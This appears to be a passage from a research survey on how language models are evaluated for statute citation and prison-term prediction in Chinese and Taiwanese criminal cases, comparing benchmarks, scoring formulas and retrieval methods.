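Llama-Taiwan-8B cites statutes most accurately, although it is one of the smallest models, with eight billion parameters. It had extra training on Taiwanese text, but it answered only 47.0% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions on criminal law correctly, compared with 82.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark paper attributes its lead in citations to memorised court judgments. The model may also have learned how Taiwanese courts write citations, which would help it match them exactly even in cases it had not seen.

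### How far the scoring explains the low figures

Taken literally, the table means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets about 19 in 20 citations wrong, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. Besides the multiple-choice questions, it wrote essay answers that scored above the pass mark for Taiwan's bar examination, although the graders were two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. It also did comparatively well on the prison terms for these same 535 cases. A model this weak at finding the law should not be able to do that, so much of the low score is probably due to the test itself.

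Exact matching is the most obvious cause. Article 339 of Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes fraud; its first paragraph covers obtaining property and its second covers obtaining other financial benefits. If the court cites "Article 339, paragraph 1" and the model writes "Article 339", the model has found the right article, but its citation doesn't match. *TW-LegalBench* gives no separate score for articles alone. If requiring the paragraph number lowered accuracy by the same proportion here as in the test by Xu and colleagues, accuracy for articles alone would be about three times as high, or 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This estimate is very rough because the proportion comes from a different task and body of law, but it suggests that paragraph numbers explain only part of the problem.

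The extraction rules could account for more. Judgments shorten the names of statutes, refer back to "the same Act", and may write article numbers in Chinese characters or in digits. A search pattern treats these as different strings unless the program defines them as equivalent. Hu and colleagues defined equivalents for statute names, but *TW-LegalBench* describes no such step. It also doesn't explain how the program decided that a provision does not exist. The program might have counted a real article with a wrong paragraph number, or a real statute under an unfamiliar name, as nonexistent.

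Missing context is a weaker explanation. A court knows the defendant's criminal record, the plea and the procedure it followed, and it cites provisions for all of these. A model given only the facts cannot determine which of those provisions apply. But if the scoring doesn't penalize omissions, the court's longer list gives the model more chances to match. Missing context therefore lowers the score mainly when the model guesses at provisions it has no basis for. The date of the case can also matter, because a paragraph number that is correct today may differ from the one in a 2014 judgment.

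Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 0.677 on the mainland test. That test provided worked examples, the procedural background and standardised statute names, did not require it to identify paragraphs within articles, and covered a different legal system. The tests differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference affected the score. The Taiwanese figures are sound evidence that models rarely reproduce a court's exact citations from the facts alone, but courts should not use them to estimate how often models rely on the wrong law. Scoring the same answers again by article, with standardised names, would give a much better estimate.

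### After a change in the law

A correct citation can become wrong when the law changes. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal question answering in Thailand, found that most of the court decisions it examined cite at least one section that has since been amended or repealed. Test collections often don't account for such changes. COHUBICOL's *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)*, a critique from a European research project on law and computing, points out that CAIL2018 does not give the period in which the courts decided its cases. Without that information, a system trained on the dataset cannot distinguish old law from new.

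Outdated reference answers can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may lose marks for applying the current law. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), which presents a Chinese legal language model, reports that changes in the law had made some reference answers wrong in LawBench, an older benchmark. Its evaluation therefore added an instruction to every question to answer according to the law as of September 2023.

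*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well judgment prediction systems adapt to amended provisions of Chinese criminal law. It divides an article of the law into six components: the offender, the act, its object, the objective conditions, the subjective conditions (such as intent) and the punishment. An amendment can widen or narrow the scope of a component, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence. Combining these possibilities gives 31 types of revision, and the researchers tested five systems on them.

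A newly amended article has few decided cases, so there may be no court outcomes to compare a prediction with. Han and colleagues therefore use metamorphic testing, in which the tester specifies how a change in the input should affect the answer. For example, if an amendment raised the minimum age of criminal responsibility for theft from 16 to 18, the prediction should change for a 17-year-old defendant but not for a 30-year-old. A system passes if its predictions match these expectations, so the tester doesn't need to know what a court would have decided.

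The systems were reliable when the amendment should not have changed the outcome but did badly when it should have. The first result is weak evidence that they took the amendment into account, because a system that ignored it would also have given the same answer. Language models adapted better than the other systems only when the amendment changed the punishment. All five systems did better when a change was explicit than when different wording only implied it, so Han and colleagues suspect that the systems match keywords. An and colleagues found the same weakness when they changed the facts of a case. For example, BERT responded to a knife but usually not to a baton.

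This failure is almost unavoidable for a trained classifier, because it has learned which facts go with which article number. If the legislature rewrites Article 266 but keeps the number, the classifier will go on applying the old rule until someone retrains it on new judgments, which take time to accumulate.

Language models have often been trained on both versions of an amended statute, but they may still apply the older one. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on Indian contract law. The model answered all 20 cases on contract formation correctly, but only seven of the ten on a 2018 amendment and related developments. Its errors tended to repeat pre-amendment reasoning. Ten cases is a very small sample, and they concern civil rather than criminal law. Still, the amendment was seven years old when OpenAI released the model, so recent training data alone would not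 have prevented the errors. Decades of earlier judgments and commentary probably outweighed the newer text in the training data.

### What retrieval repairs

The natural remedy is to look up the statute in a statute library and give the model its text. If the library is complete and current, the provision will exist, its wording will be exact, and the model won't have to supply its number from memory.

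It is still difficult for models to find the right provision and the right version of it. Xu and colleagues asked Doubao-1.5-Pro, with web search switched on, for Article 11 of China's Administrative Litigation Law as it stood on 27 June 2017. The model correctly identified the 2014 revision as the one in force on that date, but it returned text that was Article 11 in the original 1989 law and became Article 12 in 2014. An ordinary web search mixes the versions together. A library that stores each version with its dates would prevent this particular error.

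Most search software also ranks texts by similarity to the query. This works poorly for statutes, because a case description might mention timber and a buyer while the article mentions fabricated facts and property. Lou and colleagues' ZipLJP method relies on such similarity to decide which sentences of the facts to keep. It raised article accuracy on CAIL2018 by 1.5 and 2.6 points for two models and lowered it by about one point for two others. These results exclude Qwen2-7B, whose comparison score looks unusually low.

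Earlier cases help much more than general web searches. When Yang and colleagues gave models the five most similar precedents, article accuracy rose from 77.1% to 89.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 84.0% to 90.4% for QwQ-32B. When QwQ-32B searched the web for general knowledge, its accuracy barely changed, at 83.9%. Each precedent includes the article that a court applied to similar facts, so the model can reuse the court's choice instead of having to choose an article from the statute alone.

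A model that has the right statute still has to apply it. Xu and colleagues tested this on 254 guiding cases, which China's Supreme People's Court publishes as examples for lower courts to follow. They gave ten language models the facts, the ruling and the disputed question, and had another model grade each analysis against the court's reasoning. Models that recalled statutes better tended to write better analyses, with a correlation of 0.61 for articles and 0.70 for paragraphs, although ten models are too few to estimate these values precisely. Doubao-1.5-Pro was the best at recalling article numbers but came seventh, with 71.5 points out of 100, while GPT-4.1 recalled far fewer articles and scored 78.5.

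A model may also cite an authority that had little effect on its answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested six small open models on American cases by swapping the precedent and checking whether the answer changed. In one of its two tests, the answer changed in 0% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. That test had at most 24 usable cases per model and used precedents, so it is only weak evidence about statutes. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for environmental enforcement, tests the use of statutes more directly. It presents the same facts with the real provision and then with an altered one, and the answer should change only if the alteration affects the case. A court could run the same check on a system for criminal cases before trusting it to read the statutes it retrieves.

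### Invented and inapplicable citations

Retrieval and simple lookups mainly help with citations to provisions that do not exist. A clerk or a short program can check every citation against an official database, where an invented article will have no match. The error wastes some time and is embarrassing in a published judgment, but finding it takes no legal skill. Sometimes the model describes the right rule but gives the wrong number, so a reader can still find the correct provision.

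Checking that a provision exists does not catch a real provision that does not apply. To find that error, someone has to read the article, compare each of its conditions with the facts, and consider what else might fit, which is most of the work the system was supposed to save. In *TW-LegalBench*, deleting every invented citation from Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers would raise the share of its citations that are correct from 5.7% to only 7.5%. The strict scoring affects both numbers, but they show how little a lookup helps when most of the wrong citations are to real provisions. A low rate of invented citations is also a bad reason to choose a system. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate of the twelve models, and almost none of its citations were correct.

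Citing an unnecessary article on confiscation may leave the charge and the term unchanged, but citing the wrong article in place of the right one is a serious error. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this when it applied the corruption article to the village officer's false compensation records. Under the article that the prosecutors applied, there was no crime. A database search would not have caught the error, because both articles exist.

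## How errors in prison terms are measured

A predicted charge is either right or wrong, but a predicted prison term can be off by a week or by ten years, so researchers have to decide how much each error counts, and they have made very different choices. For the 2018 competition, Zhong and colleagues list a best score of 77.70 on prison terms and a best micro-F1 of 0.962 on charges, and they concluded that prison terms were still hard to predict. They are probably right, but the two scores are calculated with different formulas, so comparing them doesn't show how much harder prison terms are to predict than charges.

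In the formulas below, y is the term that the court imposed and p is the predicted term, both in months.

### Intervals and margins

Many studies divide prison terms into intervals and count a prediction as correct if the predicted and actual terms fall in the same interval. Interval accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Chen and colleagues use ten intervals. The first three are up to 6 months, 6 to 9 months and 9 to 12 months, and the last is more than 10 years.

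Because of where the boundaries fall, a prediction of 121 months is wrong if the court imposed 120, while a prediction of 180 is right if the court imposed 121. The system that Chen and colleagues built predicts an exact number of months, but they convert it to an interval to compare it with earlier work. Readers therefore can't tell from its 46% accuracy on CAIL2018 whether the other 54% of predictions missed by a month or by years.

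Interval accuracy also depends on which terms are common in the test cases. *AR-BENCH* reports that TopJudge, trained on a small version of CAIL2018, predicted the right interval in 34.7% of CAIL2018 cases and 62.3% of the benchmark's own cases, while its macro-F1 fell from 0.26 to 0.18. Accuracy was probably higher on the benchmark because more of its cases fall in a few common intervals, not because TopJudge was better at predicting sentences.

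Another approach is to count a prediction p as correct if it falls within a margin of the actual term y. A fixed margin of three months, for example, requires |p − y| ≤ 3, while a proportional margin of 10% requires |p − y| ≤ 0.1 × y. *AR-BENCH* uses the 10% margin from *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019). For a sentence of 36 months, both margins accept whole-month predictions from 33 to 39. For a sentence of six months, the fixed margin accepts three to nine months, while the 10% margin accepts only six. For a sentence of ten years, the fixed margin is stricter.

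### Errors in months and in proportion

Mean absolute error is the average of |p − y| over all cases, where p is the predicted term and y is the actual term. It is the easiest measure to understand because it is in months. But an error of six months counts the same whether the court imposed six months or ten years. Relative error, |p − y| ÷ y, corrects for this by dividing the error by the actual term.

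For their judgment-writing test, Hu and colleagues use a related score:

score = 1 − |p − y| ÷ max(p, y)

The score for a prison term is the shorter of the predicted and actual terms divided by the longer. Life and death sentences score 1 if the prediction matches and 0 if it doesn't. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average for prison terms and similar punishments, 0.786, followed by Qwen3-Max with 0.760, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.750 and GPT-5.4 with 0.748. For a three-year sentence, a score of 0.786 corresponds to a prediction of about 28 or 46 months.

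*JPO* uses relative error as a training reward, exp(−ξ × |p − y| ÷ y), where p is the predicted term, y is the actual term, and ξ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. This formula favours low guesses because a prediction can be at most 100% too low but can be any amount too high. Predicting half the actual term is an error of 50%, while predicting double is an error of 100%. If 12 months and 48 months are equally likely and ξ is 1, guessing 12 earns an average reward of 0.74 and guessing 48 earns 0.52. Training on this reward alone could therefore push a model towards predicting short sentences when the term is uncertain.

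### The log-distance score

The most widely quoted measure of this kind comes from *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a set of 20 tests of Chinese legal knowledge. The paper describes the measure as the "logarithm of the difference" between the predicted and actual prison terms, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Researchers have interpreted this wording in two ways.

*Agents on the Bench* (2024), which presents a system of several cooperating language models, takes the logarithm of the difference in months: log(|p − y| + 1) ÷ log(maximum difference + 1). The official LawBench program instead takes the difference between two logarithms. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, write out its formula, which for one case is:

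score = 1 − |log(p + 1) − log(y + 1)| ÷ log 216

The benchmark averages this over all cases. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the score depends on the ratio of the predicted term to the one the court imposed. Adding 1 to each term avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The 216 sets the bottom of the scale, so a system scores 0 if it predicts no prison time when the court imposed 215 months, almost 18 years.

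Few real errors are that extreme, so most scores fall in the upper part of the scale. A prediction of twice the actual term scores about 0.87, three times the term scores about 0.80, and ten times the term still scores about 0.57. LawBench also sets no pass mark. For this reason, Stanford AIMS Lab's *LawBench*, a web page that collects models' answers to the benchmark, leaves out the prison-term tasks.

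Fei and colleagues took 500 CAIL2018 cases without life or death sentences and gave the model the charge and article number along with the facts. The scores therefore measure how well it predicts prison terms when the charge and article are already correct. They also depend on how the scoring program reads answers. According to Hu, Xiao and colleagues, it takes the first number of months it finds, or the first number of years if there are no months. By that rule, it would read "three years and six months" as six months. An answer with no duration scores 0.

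### Three errors compared

The table applies each measure to three predictions, with ξ set to 1 and one of the intervals assumed to end at three years. For the *Agents on the Bench* measure, it uses a maximum difference of 215 months and subtracts the result from 1 so that higher is better.

| Measure | 36 months predicted as 60 | 6 months predicted as 12 | 120 months predicted as 144 | Largest error |
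|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same interval | No | No | No | All equal |
| Within 3 months | No | No | No | All equal |
| Within 10% | No | No | No | All equal |
| Absolute error | 24 months | 6 months | 24 months | 36 as 60 and 120 as 144 |
| Relative error | 67% | 100% | 20% | 6 as 12 |
| Shorter ÷ longer term | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 6 as 12 |
| *JPO* reward | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 6 as 12 |
| LawBench log-distance | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.966 | 6 as 12 |
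| *Agents on the Bench* version | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 36 as 60 and 120 as 144 |

Of the three errors, predicting 12 months for a six-month sentence is the smallest in months but the largest in proportion to the actual sentence. One of the two formulas called "log-distance" ranks it as the smallest error, and the other ranks it as the largest. If a paper reports log-distance without giving the formula, readers can't tell which errors count as serious.

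Choosing whether to measure error in months or as a percentage of the correct sentence involves a judgment about which errors matter more. Two extra years in prison are the same amount of time whether the correct sentence was three years or ten, which is an argument for using months. But a system that doubles every short sentence overstates how serious those cases are, and an average in months can obscure this because errors on long sentences can dominate it.

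### What a score of 0.907 means

*TW-LegalBench* uses the LawBench score for its Taiwanese cases, with the same boundary of 216 months. It also reports the share of predicted prison terms that fall within three months of the actual term, and uses fixed or proportional margins for other punishments. The third column of figures below converts each log-distance score into an average error factor.

| Model | Prison, within 3 months | Log-distance | Error factor | Detention, within 7 days | Probation, within 1 year | Fine, within 50% |
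|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 0.907 | 1.65 | 21.4% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| Llama-Taiwan-8B | 56.8% | 0.898 | 1.73 | 10.3% | 60.4% | 10.2% |
| Breeze-7B | 31.9% | 0.886 | 1.85 | 0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.4% | 0.876 | 1.95 | 12.9% | 21.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 40.4% | 0.872 | 1.99 | 5.7% | 21.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.5% | 0.846 | 2.29 | 2.9% | 50.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 0.834 | 2.44 | 0% | 27.4% | 4.2% |
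| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3% | 0.704 | 4.91 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, has the highest log-distance score of the twelve models tested, at 0.907. The average difference between the logarithms is (1 − 0.907) × ln 216 = 0.50, and e^0.50 is 1.65, so the typical prediction is about 1.65 times too long or too short. The first error in the previous table, where three years becomes five, also scores 0.907, so the score does not mean 91% accuracy. The conversion from score to ratio assumes that the program could read nearly all of the model's answers.

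About half of the predictions (50.3%) were within three months of the actual term. If all of these were exactly right, the rest would have to be off by an average factor of about 2.7, such as eight years instead of three, to produce the same score. The predictions within the margin must contain some error too, so the average factor for the rest is probably between 1.65 and 2.7.

Which model is best also depends on the measure. Llama-Taiwan-8B predicted more terms to within three months than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but its log-distance score is slightly lower, so it probably made larger errors when it missed. GPT-OSS-20B came within three months in only about one case in 77 but still scored 0.704 on log-distance.

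Even a system that ignores the facts can score close to 0.9. If a court imposed 6, 12, 24 and 36 months in four invented cases, predicting 12 months every time would give an average score of 0.892, higher than GPT-5.2's score on the Taiwanese cases. Real terms are often more spread out, so the result would vary from one test to another. Without a simple rule's score on the same cases, a reader can't tell how much of the 0.907 reflects an understanding of sentencing.

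Scores from different tests are also hard to compare. Hu, Xiao and colleagues report a LawBench score of 0.775 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which corresponds to an error factor of about 3.4, even though LawBench supplies the charge and the Taiwanese test doesn't. Llama-3.1-405B, an older model, scored 0.807. But on the judgment-writing test by Hu and colleagues, which also uses mainland cases, Claude scored higher than Llama, at 0.750 to 0.602. The reversal may be due to different cases and instructions, or to answers that the LawBench program misread or couldn't read. Fei and colleagues reported the share of unreadable answers separately, which helps to distinguish wrong prison terms from formatting problems.

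### Detention, probation and fines

The Taiwanese results for other punishments are mostly much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model at predicting detention, a short custodial sentence counted in days, but it came within a week of the actual term in only 21.4% of cases. For probation, Claude came within a year of the actual term in 14.6% of cases, compared with 60.4% for Llama-Taiwan-8B. Only some of the 535 test judgments impose each of these punishments, so these percentages are based on fewer cases than those for prison.

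The margin for fines is very wide. If the court imposed 20,000 Taiwan dollars, anything from 10,000 to 30,000 counts as correct. Claude predicted the fine correctly in 26.5% of cases, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 never did. A rate of exactly zero is suspicious, because even rough guesses should sometimes fall within such a wide margin. The models may have left out the fine or written it in a form that the program didn't recognise. In the mainland test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.574 for fines and Gemini 3 Pro 0.611, where 0.5 means half or double the right amount. Models in that test were clearly worse at fines than at prison terms, but they scored well above zero.

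### What the scores hide

The LawBench score does not show whether a prediction is too harsh or too lenient, or whether the law allows it. In the Hunan timber fraud, the court imposed 36 months, the minimum for fraud involving a "huge" amount. A prediction of 18 months scores 0.876 and one of 72 months scores 0.874. A court could impose 18 months only with a legal ground for going below the minimum, whereas 72 months is within the statutory range but would double the man's sentence. The 18-month prediction is realistic, since Chen and colleagues found that an earlier system recommended one to two years for this case.

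None of the other measures checks the statutory range either. *JPO* separately rewards terms that are plausible for the charge, but it judges plausibility against past sentences for that charge at all levels of seriousness. Eighteen months is a common sentence for fraud in general, so this check could easily accept it here. *AR-BENCH* comes closer to what a court needs because it treats a sentence outside the statutory limits as a separate type of error.

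Comparing only the number of months also ignores whether the defendant goes to prison at all. Hu, Xiao and colleagues describe a man who sold petrol without a licence. The court sentenced him to eight months with a year's probation, which in China suspends the prison term. DeepSeek-R1 predicted 18 months in prison and no probation. The LawBench formula gives that prediction a score of 0.86, even though the model would have imprisoned a man whose sentence the court suspended.

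When a defendant has committed several offences, the usual measures score only the total prison term, so they miss errors that cancel out, such as one term that is too long and another that is too short by the same amount. Chen, Cai and colleagues proposed predicting a term for each charge, partly because this makes the total easier to explain.

Averages also hide rare large errors. Suppose a court gives each of 100 defendants 12 months. System A predicts 95 of these terms exactly and predicts ten years for the other five. System B predicts 13.5 months for everyone. Both have a log-distance score of about 0.98. The mean absolute error distinguishes them better, at 5.4 months for A and 1.5 for B, but it doesn't show that A's predictions would add nine years to the terms of five people.

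### What a court would need to see

A court would need the median error in months, the error that only one case in 20 exceeds, and a description of the worst cases. Predictions that are too long should be reported separately from those that are too short, because they harm different people. How large an error is acceptable depends on what the court uses the system for, but a single average doesn't show how many predictions exceed that limit.

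The report should also give the share of predictions outside the statutory range and the share that confuse a suspended sentence with actual imprisonment. It should break down all of these figures by offence and sentence length, with the number of cases in each group, because accuracy on short theft sentences is weak evidence of accuracy on ten-year fraud sentences. It should count unreadable answers separately. For comparison, the same table could include results for a simple rule, such as always predicting the median past sentence for the charge.

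Researchers who compute a log-distance score already have the predicted and actual term for every case. If they published those pairs, a court could calculate the errors in months without any new experiments. Checking whether a predicted term falls within the statutory range takes more work, because someone has to record how serious the court found each offence to be.

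## Why estimates of prison terms miss

Chinese judges arrive at a prison term in steps set out in national guidelines, and an error at an early step usually carries through to the final term. According to a news report by 罗 (2021), the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, which heads the prosecution service, issued a joint version of the guidelines that took effect on 1 July 2021. It covers prison sentences for 23 common offences, including injury, robbery and drug dealing.

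### From the statutory range to the final term

The method works as follows:

1. The court decides how serious the offence is, which fixes the statutory range.
2. Within that range, it sets a starting point, the term for a basic example of the offence.
3. It adds time for further facts about the offence itself, such as the quantity of drugs or the number of victims. The result is the baseline term.
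4. It raises or lowers the baseline by a percentage for each sentencing factor. Selling drugs to minors raises it, for example, and compensating the victim lowers it.
5. It checks the result against the statutory range and fixes the final term.

Provinces add their own rules. Henan's 2014 rules listed 28 common sentencing factors, twice as many as the national guidelines at the time. For one grave form of injury, Henan's rules allowed a starting point from 10 to 13 years.

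The same factor can also affect the sentence more in one case than in another. Xinhua's *China tightens use of lenient sentencing for severe crimes* (2021) reports that, under the guidelines, courts should be strict about granting leniency in cases of organised crime, serious violence, drugs and sexual assault against minors. A system therefore can't learn one fixed reduction for a confession.

### The timber fraud, step by step

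Article 266 of the Criminal Law allows up to three years in prison for fraud involving a "large" amount, three to ten years for a "huge" amount, and ten years to life for an "especially huge" one. It does not define these amounts in yuan. *三部门:电信网络诈骗价值3000元以上可判刑* (张 and 阚, 2016) reports that a national document sets the three thresholds at 3,000, 30,000 and 500,000 yuan for fraud by telephone or online. In the timber case, the court applied a Hunan notice under which 50,000 yuan is a huge amount, so the range was three to ten years.

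Near a threshold, a small difference between cases can change the sentencing range. If Hunan's threshold is exactly 50,000 yuan, a fraud of 40,000 yuan there carries at most three years in prison when committed in person, but at least three years when committed by phone.

The court's reasoning, as Chen and colleagues reproduce it, does not give a starting point or a baseline for the defendant, Deng. Suppose both were 42 months. The Hunan guidelines allow a reduction of up to 40% for a defendant who compensates the victim and obtains forgiveness. The full reduction would bring the term down to about 25 months, even before the court considers Deng's confession. But without a specific legal ground, the court cannot go below the statutory minimum of 36 months, which was Deng's sentence.

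PLJP, an earlier system that gives a language model statutes and similar cases, cited the right article but missed the local threshold. It placed 50,000 yuan in the lowest range and suggested one to two years in prison. The table uses illustrative baselines to show how the wrong range alone can produce such an answer.

| Step | With the Hunan threshold | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Huge | Large |
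| Statutory range | 36 to 120 months | Up to 36 months |
| Baseline term | 42 months | 30 months |
| After a 40% reduction | 25 months | 18 months |
| Final term | 36 months, the minimum | 18 months |

Both columns use correct arithmetic and the same mitigating factors. Chen and colleagues note that PLJP made little use of the confession and the forgiveness, so it may have reached its answer differently.

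Their own system predicted 36 months. It looked up Article 266, which did not specify whether 50,000 yuan was a "huge" amount, so it searched the guidelines for the threshold. A further search returned the 40% reduction. But its written reasoning gives no starting point or baseline in months and never calculates the reduction, going straight from the mitigating factors to the statutory minimum.

That shortcut works here because the 36-month minimum keeps errors in the middle steps from changing the sentence. With a full 40% reduction, every baseline from 36 to 60 months leads to a 36-month sentence. In a more serious fraud with a baseline of 84 months, the reduced term would be about 50 months, well above the minimum, so a mistake in the baseline would change the sentence.

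### A system that looks up the rules

The system, called MSR², is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about eight billion parameters. While reasoning about a case, it can write a search query and choose which of four libraries to search: statutes, law books, past judgments or local sentencing guidelines. A search program ranks judgments and guidelines by the words they share with the query, which suits offence names and amounts of money, and ranks statutes by how close their meaning is to the query's.

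During training, the model writes eight answers to each case. Each answer earns 0.8 for putting the prison term in the right interval and up to 0.2 for its list of sentencing factors, which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, grades. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the average of the eight. A prediction one month over the boundary of an interval loses the same 0.8 as one that is eight years too long, so the reward does little to discourage very large errors.

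Chen and colleagues used 80% of their 82,138 CAIL2018 cases for training, 10% for checking progress and 10%, about 8,200 cases, for testing. They also tested on CJO22, a separate collection of 1,698 cases whose fact descriptions are nearly four times as long. The table gives the share of predicted terms that fell in the correct interval.

| System | CAIL2018 | CJO22 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word-count classifier | 42.1% | 33.2% |
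| BERT, trained on past cases | 42.3% | 33.6% |
| PLJP with GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked directly | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked directly | 11.4% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 20.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 28.2% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 41.8% | 37.6% |
| MSR² | 46.2% | 44.3% |

MSR² has the highest accuracy on both collections, with a larger lead on CJO22. It still predicts the wrong interval in more than half of cases. Its macro-F1 is 0.29 on CAIL2018 and 0.28 on CJO22, so it does poorly on some of the ten intervals.

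Some systems have scored above 46%. Lou and colleagues report 63.9% for their best system on CAIL2018, with a macro-F1 of 0.36. They also report 57.8% for a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, while Chen and colleagues report 37.2% for a model of the same family and size. BERT, however, scored lower in Lou and colleagues' study (31.7%) than in Chen and colleagues' (42.3%). The two groups selected their cases differently and may have grouped the terms differently too, so only comparisons within each study mean much.

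### Knowing the usual sentence

The Qwen3-8B rows show the effect of different methods on the same underlying model. When asked directly, the model does little better than a random choice among ten intervals. Reasoning and retrieval together raise its score on CAIL2018 by 17 points, while fine-tuning on past cases, without retrieval, raises it by 30. The small model's main weakness was probably poor information about the sentences courts usually impose.

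Some of that gain may come from learning which intervals are common. A simple neural network in the same study had an accuracy of 39.4% but a macro-F1 of only 0.16, as would be expected if it usually predicted the most common intervals.

白 (2010), in *裸刑均值的意义*, examined more than 70,000 sentencing decisions from 77 courts and found that sentences were well below the middle of the statutory range. The middle of the three-to-ten-year range is 78 months, more than twice what Deng received. A model that identifies the correct range but predicts its middle will therefore tend to overestimate the term. The decisions in the study predate the 2021 guidelines, so the size of the gap may have changed.

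*JPO* trained and tested small models on judgments from 2024 to 2026. Its version of Qwen2.5-7B reached a macro-F1 of 0.94 on articles and 0.93 on charges, but it scored only 0.55 on prison terms, which are scored with a different formula that penalizes small errors heavily. If every prediction were off by the same proportion, a score of 0.55 would mean an error of 20%, or about seven months on a three-year sentence. If the errors vary, the same score means a larger average error.

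The researchers removed the group of training rewards that includes a comparison with past sentences for the same charge. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for predicting prison terms then fell from 0.54 to 0.48, while its score for charges hardly changed. This fits the idea that models need to learn the usual sentence, but doesn't prove it, because the same group also rewards agreement between facts and articles and between articles and charges.

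### Missing rules and arithmetic

Chen and colleagues tested how much the wider libraries matter by training a version of MSR² that could search only statutes. They compared the two versions on CJO22 during training:

| Training step | Full system | Statutes only | No reward for sentencing factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0% | 28.1% | 29.0% |
| 40 | 35.9% | 32.7% | 33.0% |
| 80 | 35.6% | 34.4% | 34.5% |
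| 100 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 33.5% |
| 120 | 38.4% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| 140 | 38.4% | 35.1% | 36.2% |

At the last step shown, access to guidelines, judgments and books added 3.3 percentage points, or about 56 of the 1,698 cases. The experiment removed all three at once, so it doesn't show how much the local guidelines contributed on their own.

The comparison also stops early in training. The full system reaches 38.4% in this table but 44.3% in the main results. With the stated batch size of 256, one pass through the training cases takes about 257 steps, so the 44.3% figure probably comes from later in training. By then, the wider libraries could help more or less than they do in this table.

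Missing local rules explain some errors, including a serious one in the timber case, but probably not most of them. Even the finished system, which could search 200 guideline documents, put more than half of the terms in the wrong interval. In some of those cases, the search may have missed a rule that was in the documents.

The arithmetic is simple once a system has the right numbers and the right method for combining them. With a baseline of 60 months and reductions of 40% and 10%, adding the percentages gives a term of 30 months, while applying them one after the other gives 32.4 months.

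The evidence on how often language models get the arithmetic wrong is only indirect. Writing out the reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on CAIL2018 from 12.8% to 25.6%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 26.5% to 27.7%. If bad arithmetic were a major cause of the larger model's errors, written steps would probably have helped it more. It more likely errs in choosing a starting point, a baseline and percentages.

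Another approach is to build the calculation into the software, as *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) does for intentional injury. Its model sets the starting point at the bottom of the legally prescribed range for starting points and treats the numbers of seriously and slightly injured victims as separate factors. The researchers chose the bottom of the range after comparing several options, which is consistent with 白's finding that real sentences are relatively low. A person can inspect each part of such a model, but someone has to build a version for each offence.

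### Sentencing factors that systems miss or invent

A system with the right rules can still miss a fact that triggers one of them. If Deng's baseline had been 60 months, a system that missed the forgiveness could have predicted a term two years too long. Inventing a factor also causes errors. A model that assumes remorse because most defendants express it will shorten the predicted term without any basis in the case.

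MSR² addresses this problem by grading lists of sentencing factors. The grading model marks a list down if a factor contradicts the facts, has no support in them, or is too vague to check. Removing these grades from the reward lowered accuracy by 2.2 points at the last step in the table above, and by one to four points at earlier steps after training began. Better lists of factors therefore seem to lead to somewhat better predictions of prison terms.

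The lists are difficult to judge. Three legal experts rated them for 200 cases on a scale from 1 to 10, and the correlation among their ratings was 0.64. Qwen3-32B's grades had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' combined ratings, while GPT-4o's had a correlation of only 0.32. A court therefore could not rely on a language model to check the factors just because it is well known. These figures measure agreement about overall quality, so they do not show how often the lists omitted a factor or included an invented one.

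Shortening the case description may remove factors that affect the prison term. A sentence about compensation or a confession has little in common with the definition of theft, so Lou and colleagues' trimming method could easily drop it. For four of their models, trimming raised charge accuracy on CAIL2018 but changed prison-term accuracy by −2.7, −1.3, +1.9 and +2.4 points. The loss of sentencing factors could explain the mixed results for prison terms, but the study did not test this.

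### Facts that the text leaves out

Even a system that interpreted the fact description perfectly would make some errors, because the court had information that the description leaves out. For example, a previous conviction may appear in the opening part of a judgment, but many studies give the model only the court's findings of fact. The model then has to estimate the prison term without information about the defendant's record.

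*LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of fairness in sentencing by language models, handles such gaps by telling the models to treat any sentencing factor the case description doesn't mention, such as surrender or remorse, as absent. This discourages the models from inventing facts and makes their answers easier to compare. In a test against real sentences, though, the same instruction would make a model assume that a defendant had no criminal record whenever the description didn't mention one.

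Fines illustrate the problem. According to 罗, the 2021 guidelines direct courts to consider the defendant's ability to pay. But an account of a theft or fraud seldom includes the defendant's income or assets. 彭's study of theft sentencing, *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构*, also found that the guidelines then in force gave judges too little direction on fines. Both problems may help explain why even the best model Hu and colleagues tested averaged only 0.61 out of 1 on fines.

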